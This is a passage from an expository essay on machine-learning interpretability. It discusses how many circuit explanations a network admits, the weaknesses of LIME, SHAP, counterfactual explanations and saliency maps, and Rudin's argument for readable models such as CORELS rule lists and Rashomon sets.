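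In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started from the algorithm. XOR can be built from simpler operations in 56 ways within the depth they allowed. They tried only two of these on the network and found 159 mappings with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. Altogether, more than 45,000 explanations passed, and most were incompatible with one another. They had already excluded trivial variants, such as those that only swap the labels 0 and 1.

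As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, yielded 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might be different, though they think anyone who expects this should show why. Some evidence from larger models has since appeared. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that an explanation would name, in pre-trained language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had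 high confidence. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that just replacing the example inputs with others that mean the same can also produce a substantially different circuit.

Some of this variety comes from tests that are too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher deletes one unit, the other still gives the right output, so each unit on its own counts as a perfect circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. A stronger test is to set the first unit to 0 when the input is 1. The real system still outputs 1 because of the second unit, but the circuit that contains only the first unit outputs 0. Only the circuit with both units passes every test of this kind.

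For the same reason, the components researchers find depend on whether they damage or restore them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts a finding by Heimersheim and Nanda about systems with parallel paths like this one. Researchers who damage one component at a time miss both paths, since each compensates for the other. Researchers who instead start from a damaged run and restore one component at a time find both. When the components work in series and all of them are necessary, damaging them one at a time reveals them, but restoring them one at a time does not.

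### When the mapping does the work

Rotation is a simple way to search for a variable, but the definition of causal abstraction allows more complex mappings. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on the mappings' complexity, and under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task can pass the interchange test on any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it.

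The three-number network shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose it follows hypothesis A, but somebody wants to show that it follows B. Different inputs produce different activations, so a complicated enough mapping can detect from them that the base was (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9). B requires the output 15, so the mapping only has to insert activations that lead to 15. The network then passes the test for B, even though the mapping did the addition.

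Sutter and colleagues then trained neural networks as mappings and tried them on networks that could not do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, these mappings reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80% for a network with random weights. The researchers also tested the Pythia language models on sentences with two names. For example, if Juana and Kristi found a mango and the text continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm under test first works out the order of the names and then picks one of them. With a complicated mapping, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size almost perfectly.

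The theorem is broader than the experimental results. One algorithm for the pairs task, which begins by copying the first object, stayed at about 50% with every type of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their mapping network was too small for it. Still, the random models show that an unfaithful explanation can get a near-perfect score, so such a score proves little by itself.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an older form of this problem. They argued that if we define running a program loosely enough, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard answer that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted mappings, so researchers have to justify the class they choose.

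### Which mappings and explanations to accept

Researchers usually permit only linear mappings, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues' own results give some support for this choice. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear mapping fitted well only after training, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, whereas a complicated mapping scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear view, but that they cannot justify it formally. The linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may have learned part of the task too.

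Limiting the mappings a test allows also assumes something about how networks store information. Csordás and colleagues found small networks that remember a sequence by storing each item in the direction of a pattern of activations and the item's position in the pattern's size. A linear mapping cannot separate the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pre-trained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly. Still, a failed linear test can mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the network stores the algorithm's variables in another form.

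An explanation must also predict new cases. Sutter and colleagues fitted a mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it did badly on sentences with other names. If the mapping had captured a real variable for the order of the names, it should have worked for any names. The new cases have to differ in a relevant way, though, because the same kind of mapping did well on new sentences with familiar names. For the loan network, one could fit the mapping on applicants from some districts and test it on applicants from others.

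Prediction can also be a reason to prefer a slightly inaccurate algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that gets the pairs task right except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, but the simple algorithm without it may better predict what the network does elsewhere. We can say that the network has mistaken the two objects for the same only if we use the simple algorithm as the standard.

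One can also accept several explanations of the same network. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a network may not mind having several explanations, and under explanatory pragmatism each would be acceptable if it served its purpose.

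This works less well when the explanations differ on something that matters. Suppose that one valid circuit in the loan network runs through units that carry the applicant's address and another does not. The bank could send the regulator whichever it preferred. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines this kind of filing by varying seven defensible choices in the analysis and tracing their effects on a statement for a regulator. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were more than different descriptions of one mechanism. The regulator should ask for an experiment where the circuits predict different results, such as changing the units that carry the address while leaving the rest of the network running. If no experiment inside the network could distinguish two explanations, she would have much less reason to care which one she received.

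### When two networks share an interpretation

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 networks that learned to tell without error whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that reliably carried this information when swapped. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. But networks with different numbers of these units may still use the same algorithm.

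Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks follow the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check all such networks, so they use a sample. They alter components of the first network that seem to play no part in the task, which should give a variant with the same interpretation. Then they check whether the first network's activations are more similar to the variant's than to the second network's. If all three networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer about half the time. They repeat the test with the two networks' roles swapped and combine the results into a score called congruity, which is near 1 when the variant is closer about half the time and near 0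 when it is always closer.

To check the congruity score, they wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They made 100 networks for each algorithm. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how similar different algorithms are.

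They then turned to language models on the task with two names, where earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this is right, researchers could study the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply their findings on this task to the one with 2.8 billion. However, two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

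The earlier difficulties also apply to this method. Making variants requires knowing which components are irrelevant, which depends on having found the right circuit. The method compares activations linearly, so it may miss nonlinear similarities. Sun and Toneva also show that equivalence depends on the level of description. If the description covers only inputs and outputs, and mappings are unrestricted, all networks that do the task count as equivalent. Whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same way of adding therefore depends on which differences between them we decide should count.

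## What do explanations of single decisions leave out?

The tests for causal abstraction require access to a network's activations and a hypothesis about what they represent. Data scientists who have to explain a single decision usually choose quicker post hoc methods. Many of these involve changing the input, running the model again and recording any change in the output, without examining the model's internals.

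Two loan models show what such methods keep and lose. Both take two inputs, whether the applicant has a job and whether she has collateral, such as a house that the bank could sell if she stopped paying. The strict model approves a loan only if she has both. The lenient model approves it if she has either. Anna has both, so both models approve her loan. If she lost her job, the strict model would refuse her and the lenient model would not. An explanation of Anna's approval that is the same for both models therefore leaves out whether she would still be approved without a job, which she might well want to know.

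### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a surrogate model to the complex model's outputs on similar inputs only. To explain why a model assigned an online post to a topic, LIME makes thousands of copies of the post with random words deleted and runs the model on every copy. It then fits the results with a linear model in which each word present adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The output is a short list of words with these amounts. For photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

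Of all the surrogates g that it could fit, LIME looks for the one that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the complex model and x is the original post. L is the misfit between the two models:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ lists the words it still contains, and πₓ(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g, such as the number of words it uses. Using more words usually improves the fit, which lowers L, but makes g harder to read, which raises Ω. The formula thus expresses the trade between fidelity and intelligibility, and Ribeiro and colleagues introduce it under the heading "Fidelity-Interpretability Trade-off".

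The formula does not determine how much fidelity one extra word is worth. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for up to K words and to infinity beyond that, so no gain in fidelity can justify going over the limit. They suggest that K could depend on how much the user can handle, but they kept it constant.

Lists like these can expose bad models. One classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME's lists included "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject, but 99% of the training posts containing it were in the atheism group. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students,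 of whom 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

LIME is well suited to revealing faults of this kind, because what matters is whether the model uses the snow at all. A test of LIME's fidelity also measured whether it could identify the inputs a model uses. The test used classifiers simple enough to read, each relying on at most ten words, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words. Neither result shows whether LIME can convey how a model *combines* its inputs.

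Anna's loan is a case where the combination matters. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, the best linear fit to each model's decisions in the four possible cases is:

Strict: −0.25 + 0.5 × job + 0.5 × collateral

Lenient: 0.25 + 0.5 × job + 0.5 × collateral

Each formula is off by 0.25 on every decision and explains two thirds of the variance, so reporting the fit would not help Anna tell the models apart. The formulas differ only in their constant, which a list of slopes does not include.

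This fit treats all four cases equally, whereas LIME gives more weight to cases close to Anna's. If each missing item halves a case's weight, both slopes become 0.67 for the strict model and 0.33 for the lenient one. If the fit ignores the applicant who has neither item, the slopes become 1 and 0. Those are the correct effects of losing one item, but slopes of 0 could lead Anna to think that neither item matters to the lenient model, even though it would refuse her if she lost both. The size of the neighbourhood therefore affects whether the slopes show only the effect of losing one item or also reflect the loss of both. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 paper on uncertainty in LIME, warns more generally that fitting introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

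### SHAP: dividing up the output

When several people earn money together, how much should each of them get? The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed imagining that they join the group one at a time, noting how much the total rises as each one joins, and averaging over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to machine learning under the name SHAP. The input variables take the place of the people, and the model's output takes the place of the money. The method needs the model, one input and a baseline, which fills in for the variables that have not yet joined. It returns a number for each variable, its attribution:

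φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of variables other than i, |S| is the number of variables in S, and n is the total number of variables. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the variables in S come before variable i.

If the baseline is an applicant with neither a job nor collateral, Anna's two items can be added in only two orders. In the strict model, whichever item comes first adds nothing and the second adds 1. In the lenient model, the first adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Each item therefore averages 0.5 in both models. "And" and "or" differ in whether the first or the second item contributes, and averaging over the orders removes that difference.

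The linear fit came with a measure of its error, but nothing about Anna's Shapley values suggests that anything is missing, because they add up to exactly 1, the difference between her result and the baseline's. The strict model equals job × collateral, and the lenient one equals job + collateral − job × collateral. One more number, the coefficient of job × collateral, would therefore distinguish them, since it is 1 in the strict model and −1 in the lenient one. But with 20 variables, there are 190 pairs that might need such a number.

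Lundberg and Lee recommend Shapley values because they alone satisfy three conditions. The attributions plus the baseline's output must equal the model's output. An absent variable must get zero. And if a model changes so that a variable contributes at least as much as before, whichever other variables are present, its attribution must not fall. LIME's usual settings can violate these conditions, but Lundberg and Lee derive weights for the altered copies that make a LIME-style fit produce Shapley values. However, they prove uniqueness only among explanations that give each variable one number and add the numbers up, and they do not show that such a sum describes a model well when its variables interact.

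Attributions also depend on the baseline. If the bank compares Anna with an applicant who has a job but no collateral, collateral gets 1 and her job gets 0 under the strict model, while both get 0 under the lenient model. The baseline acts like the unspoken alternative in Miller's account of why-questions, and an attribution is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

With 20 variables, the formula covers more than half a million sets for each variable, so programs estimate the result from a sample of sets. Many also treat the variables as independent, so they may run the model on people who cannot exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and include those outputs in the explanation.

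### Counterfactuals: the nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, found that local surrogates could give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance, even when a model had only one variable. They also doubted that laypeople could use these surrogates. They proposed instead telling people what would have led to a different decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £45,000.

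To find such a statement, a program needs the model, the person's data x and the desired output y′. It searches for altered data x′ that minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the person's actual data. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

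d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much variable k differs between people. Dividing by it makes a change cheap if people vary widely in that respect. This distance also favours changing a few variables and leaving the rest alone, which keeps the explanation short.

Counterfactuals distinguish Anna's two models. The strict model would have refused her if she had lost either her job or her collateral, but the lenient one only if she had lost both. However, counterfactuals can leave out requirements that a person already meets. Ben has a job but no collateral, so the strict model refuses him. The smallest change that would get him approved is to acquire collateral, and the explanation need not mention his job, because it assumes that everything else stays the same. If Ben then leaves his job while saving for a house to use as collateral,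 the model will refuse him again.

The choice of distance measure can change the advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They then asked what would have given an average prediction to a student with an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With an ordinary squared distance, the answer was mainly to raise his grade average to 8.4, which is impossible. When they adjusted for how much each variable varies, the answer for the same student was a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. With the distance they recommend, only his exam score had to change, to 34.9.

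This network also depended on race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. The search at first returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −1. After Wachter and colleagues restricted the value to 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for black students included changing their race to white, which is evidence that race affected their predictions. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, so an auditor who saw only those might conclude that the network ignored it. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference.

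With photographs, the smallest change that alters a classifier's output is often too small for people to see. Attackers look for changes like these to fool image classifiers. Wachter and colleagues therefore think counterfactuals will not reliably explain image classifications until researchers can better describe what makes an altered image realistic.

### Saliency maps and their tests

Explanations of image classifiers are often saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the classifier's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real image.

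Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects its reasoning should change. In another, they trained a network on randomly assigned labels. This network never learned the real task, so its maps should not pick out the parts of an image that matter for that task.

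Some maps hardly changed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which the outline of a bird stays visible in the Gradient × Input map throughout the randomisation, while the SmoothGrad map changes a great deal. Multiplying by the pixel values puts part of the picture into the map, which probably explains the outline. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes maps for a handwritten zero that looked sensible even though the network had been trained on random labels and could only guess. It reports that only two of the methods fully passed both tests. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failures to edge detection, a technique that traces outlines in an image without any trained model. A map that traces outlines can be highly plausible because it marks the object that people would look at.

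Judging whether a map has changed can be difficult, because for some methods two maps looked nearly identical but differed on numerical measures. Passing the test is also only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still misrepresent what the network does with the pixels.

Later researchers have adopted the weight test as a routine check. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports maps that pass both this test and one by Hooker and colleagues, which involves deleting the highlighted pixels from the training images and training a new classifier. The new classifier's accuracy fell steeply as more pixels were deleted, so the highlighted pixels carried useful information. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also finds that maps from an image network called HiT change greatly when its weights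 are randomized.

### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree about whether the applicant's bankruptcy counted for or against refusing the loan.

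Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. One network used seven variables to predict whether COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had rated a defendant high or low risk. For this network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On sentences from news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same position to under 10% of their 11 highest-ranked words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was 0.001.

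In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on if they thought the two disagreed. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition favour the more plausible explanation, and would have favoured the bird's outline. Of the 14 participants who had come across disagreements in their own work, 7 had personal rules of thumb, 5 had no way to resolve them and 2 used some measure of fidelity. The sample is small, but it does not suggest that the profession has a settled procedure.

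*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with the amount of disagreement adjustable. That might spare practitioners some confusion, but agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful. The equal-weight linear fit and the Shapley values agree perfectly about Anna, yet neither shows the difference between her two models. Methods can also disagree without either being wrong, since a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while a Shapley value depends on the distance from a baseline.

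### What an attribution can prove

When SHAP or Integrated Gradients gives an applicant's income a positive attribution, a higher income would not necessarily improve her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for a large group of methods that includes these two.

These methods are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if a model just adds up a separate effect for each variable, each variable's attribution depends only on its own effect.

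An attribution that satisfies completeness may not show whether a small change in a variable would raise or lower the score. Suppose a model uses only income and gives an approval score of 0.6 to an applicant with an income of 30 and 0.2 to the baseline income of 20. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.4, the difference between the two scores. But the score might rise steadily from 20 to beyond 30, or it might peak at 28 and already be falling at 30. The attribution is the same in both cases, although a little more income would help the applicant in the first and harm her in the second.

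The theorem generalises this. Someone looks at an attribution and has to decide between two claims about the model near a given input, for example that its output rises with income or that it falls. Her specificity is the probability that she accepts the first claim when it is true, and her sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true, each taken for the model on which she does worst. Then

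specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the input and differ elsewhere by just enough to have the same attribution. The class of models must be flexible enough to contain both, as ordinary neural networks are. The theorem does not cover LIME, and it assumes that inputs vary continuously, so the loan models, with their yes-or-no inputs, illustrate the problem but fall outside the theorem.

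Attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for the ones in a proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. All of the methods give the right answer for linear models, which rarely need a post hoc explanation.

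Some people have relied on inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion did not change the treatment's effect on survival. That conclusion may be true, but the Shapley values alone do not establish it.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model enough times to find out. They graded the methods this way, making 20 copies of an input, changing one variable a little in each, and comparing the outputs. A bank could do the same with an applicant's income. Many more runs are needed when many variables may matter together. They estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a classifier, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, if the output cannot change too abruptly.

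*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a problem that remains even if an explanation describes its own model correctly. It proves that when input variables are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of variables in order) at once. Suppose that applicants' income and spending rise and fall together. One training run may produce a network that relies mostly on income, and the next an equally accurate one that relies mostly on spending. A faithful ranking has to change between the two networks, so it is not stable. Ranking the two variables as equal would be stable but not complete.

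The core proof is four lines long and has been verified in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The gap between the two variables depends on the type of model and is widest for the lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one of two correlated variables and drop the other. A bank that retrains its model every month could therefore give an applicant a different main reason each time, even if her circumstances and the model's accuracy stayed the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a template for disclosing this instability.

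### Narrower questions

Defenders can reply that these methods answer narrower questions than their users suppose. Their inventors often set modest aims. Ribeiro and colleagues claim fidelity only near one input, and warn that a linear surrogate may fail even there if the model is very non-linear. They also note that a list of image patches could not explain a model that labels photographs as retro because of their sepia tint. Wachter and colleagues want to help people understand, contest or change a decision, and do not try to convey the model's logic. They recommend using statistics on many decisions to find systematic bias. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as one of several checks on a model.

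| Method | Question it answers | Conclusion it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which few parts of the input best predict the output in a chosen neighbourhood, if their effects add up? | The same parts matter for other inputs |
| SHAP | How should the difference from the baseline's output be divided among the variables? | Raising a variable with a positive value will raise the output |
| Counterfactual explanation | Which change, smallest by a chosen measure, would have led to another decision? | Variables it does not mention are irrelevant |
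| Gradient saliency map | Which pixels would affect the score most if they changed very slightly? | Removing these pixels would change the decision |

The reply defends the methods well, but not every use of them. A Shapley value correctly measures an input's share of the model's output, but few applicants ask about that. If a bank sends it to someone who wants to know what to change, the explanation may be misleading even when the calculation is correct. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and rejects post hoc explanations of black-box models for high-stakes decisions.

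The bank can find out whether Anna would still get the loan without her job by changing that one input and running the model again. It needs none of these methods to do so, but it does need to know that this is what she wants to ask.

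## Can a model be made simple enough to need no separate explanation?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes that courts, hospitals and banks use models that people can read for themselves. Her main argument concerns surrogates, which are simpler models built to imitate a black box such as a bank's neural network. If a surrogate always agreed with the network, the bank could use the surrogate instead. If it agreed 90% of the time, it would misrepresent the network's decision for one applicant in ten, and nobody could tell from a single explanation whether that explanation was wrong. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the surrogate nor the network.

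A surrogate may use different variables from the model it imitates, even if its outputs are nearly the same. In the data on American defendants that Rudin has worked with, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate could imitate a risk model fairly well with a rule about race even if the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook a surrogate's variables for those of the original model when it fitted a linear model to scores from COMPAS, a program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She would rather call such surrogates summaries of predictions than explanations.

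The argument has less force against explanations that do not imitate the whole model. "Anna would lose the loan if she lost her job" can be exactly true of a network, and the bank would still need the network to decide about everyone else. An imperfect explanation may also be faithful enough for some inputs, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue. But Rudin's proposal still holds, because the bank has little reason to keep the network if a readable model predicts as well.

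### A rule list and a secret score

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for a readable model that could match COMPAS. They used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, and tried to predict who would face a new charge within two years. They split the data into training and test cases in ten ways. In seven of the ten, their program, CORELS, produced this list or one very like it:

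1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

| | CORELS rule list | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | Age, sex, number of prior offences | More than 130 factors |
| Can a defendant check the result? | Yes, by reading the list | No, the formula is a trade secret |
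| Average accuracy on test cases | 66.5% | 66.0% |

Neither result is impressive, since predicting "no" for everyone would be right about 54% of the time. But the 130 factors gave COMPAS no advantage, and they create more chances for error. Rudin points out that if clerks mistyped 1% of the entries, most forms would contain a mistake. With 130 independent entries, about 73% of forms would have at least one.

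CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

For the list above, λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct the predictions for at least half a percent of the training cases. Unlike LIME's complexity penalty, which applies to an approximation of the model, this one applies to the model itself, so reading the list involves no loss of fidelity.

The search is hard because CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, which can form almost 1.8 million sequences of three. It can skip most of them because the first matching rule determines a person's prediction, so later rules cannot correct earlier mistakes. When a list's opening rules score worse than the best complete list so far, CORELS discards every list that begins with them. It usually finds the best list within seconds and proves within about ten minutes that no other list built from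 these conditions does better on the training data.

A judge can answer what-if questions from the list alone. A man of 20 with no prior offences gets a "yes", but would get a "no" a year later if he still had none. She can also see where an unfair result might come from. Both COMPAS and the rule lists wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. The lists do not use race, but the black defendants in these data tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues claim that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can see the model, not that their lists are fair.

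COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin says experts designed it by hand, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Beating COMPAS therefore doesn't show that a simple model can match a complicated one. Angelino and colleagues' lists provide better evidence because they were also about as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

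### Why an accurate simple model may exist

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f, out of all those under consideration, for which

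error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

Both errors are measured on the training data, and θ is the extra error one is willing to accept. If the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 21% wrong.

A large Rashomon set makes it likely that one of the accurate models is simple. We can picture models as points on a map, with models that make similar predictions close together. If every point on the map has a simple model within a mile, and the accurate models fill a circle with a one-mile radius, then at least one simple model must lie inside that circle. The argument fails if the accurate models cover too small an area, or if simple models are too thinly spread to come close to the complex ones.

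Rudin and her colleagues attribute large Rashomon sets to noisy data, in which people with identical records can have different outcomes. In an interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin cites loan decisions and criminal risk as cases where the data are too noisy to support very complex models. Noise makes it hard to tell from the data which of two models is better. The accuracies of CORELS and COMPAS, for instance, differed by half a percentage point, but each varied by nearly two points between sets of test cases. A complex model is also more likely to learn accidents of its training data, which do not help with new cases.

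Measuring a Rashomon set directly is difficult, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, offers the rule of thumb that the set is probably large if several very different learning methods perform about equally well. Semenova and colleagues examined 52 public datasets, allowing increasingly complex models on each. Every time, the training error fell and then levelled off, while accurate models became a smaller share of the models allowed. They suggest that modellers stop adding complexity near the point where the error levels off.

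Rudin gives evidence for the loan case in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). Breiman believed that accurate models generally had to be complex. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, replied that his models performed equally well with anywhere from 27 to 36 variables. His readable scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm. She adds that Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow. A linear model has to change its estimate of the risk of reoffending by the same amount for every extra year of age, although the real risk falls and then levels off. A generalised additive model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results, so it can follow this pattern and still fit on a sheet of paper.

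Readable models can also help people improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more when engineers read the simple models and noticed errors in the records. This is her own account of one project, but comparisons on fixed data cannot show this benefit.

Simple models take more expertise to build. When the Rashomon set is large, two readable models may also be equally accurate and still disagree about the same applicant. She could read a faithful reason for either model's decision, but neither reason would explain why the bank chose one model over the other.

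For ordinary tables of records, the evidence is strong enough that a bank should have to justify using a network. Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would require organisations to report how well readable models performed on the same task.

Rudin does not apply the argument from noise to every task. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the label is not noisy, and she accepts that complex networks dominate image and language tasks. A lack of noise does not easily explain their success with language, since many different words can follow the same text. Large networks still predict the next word much better than small ones, which suggests that noise alone does not guarantee an accurate simple model.

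### Readable as a whole or in parts

A network that recognises birds is too large to write out on a sheet of paper, but it might be readable in a weaker sense. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) defines two properties, both of which the rule list has. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.

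A linear model with 5,000 variables may be decomposable, because each weight shows how much one variable adds to the score. But a clerk who took ten seconds per multiplication would need almost 14 hours to compute one result. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are inherently readable, since large ones can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes the size of a decision tree from the length of the path that one case takes through it. A tree may have thousands of branches and still reach each decision after ten questions.

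Understanding every part separately can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who saw only a positive weight might conclude that vaccines cause flu.

### Making a network go through human concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that have to predict concepts chosen by people before they give an answer. In one task, a network first judged ten features of a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and then used only those ten values to grade the severity of arthritis. The structure is

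x-ray → concepts → grade

If the network mistakes a smudge for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct the bone spur value and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of a standard network.

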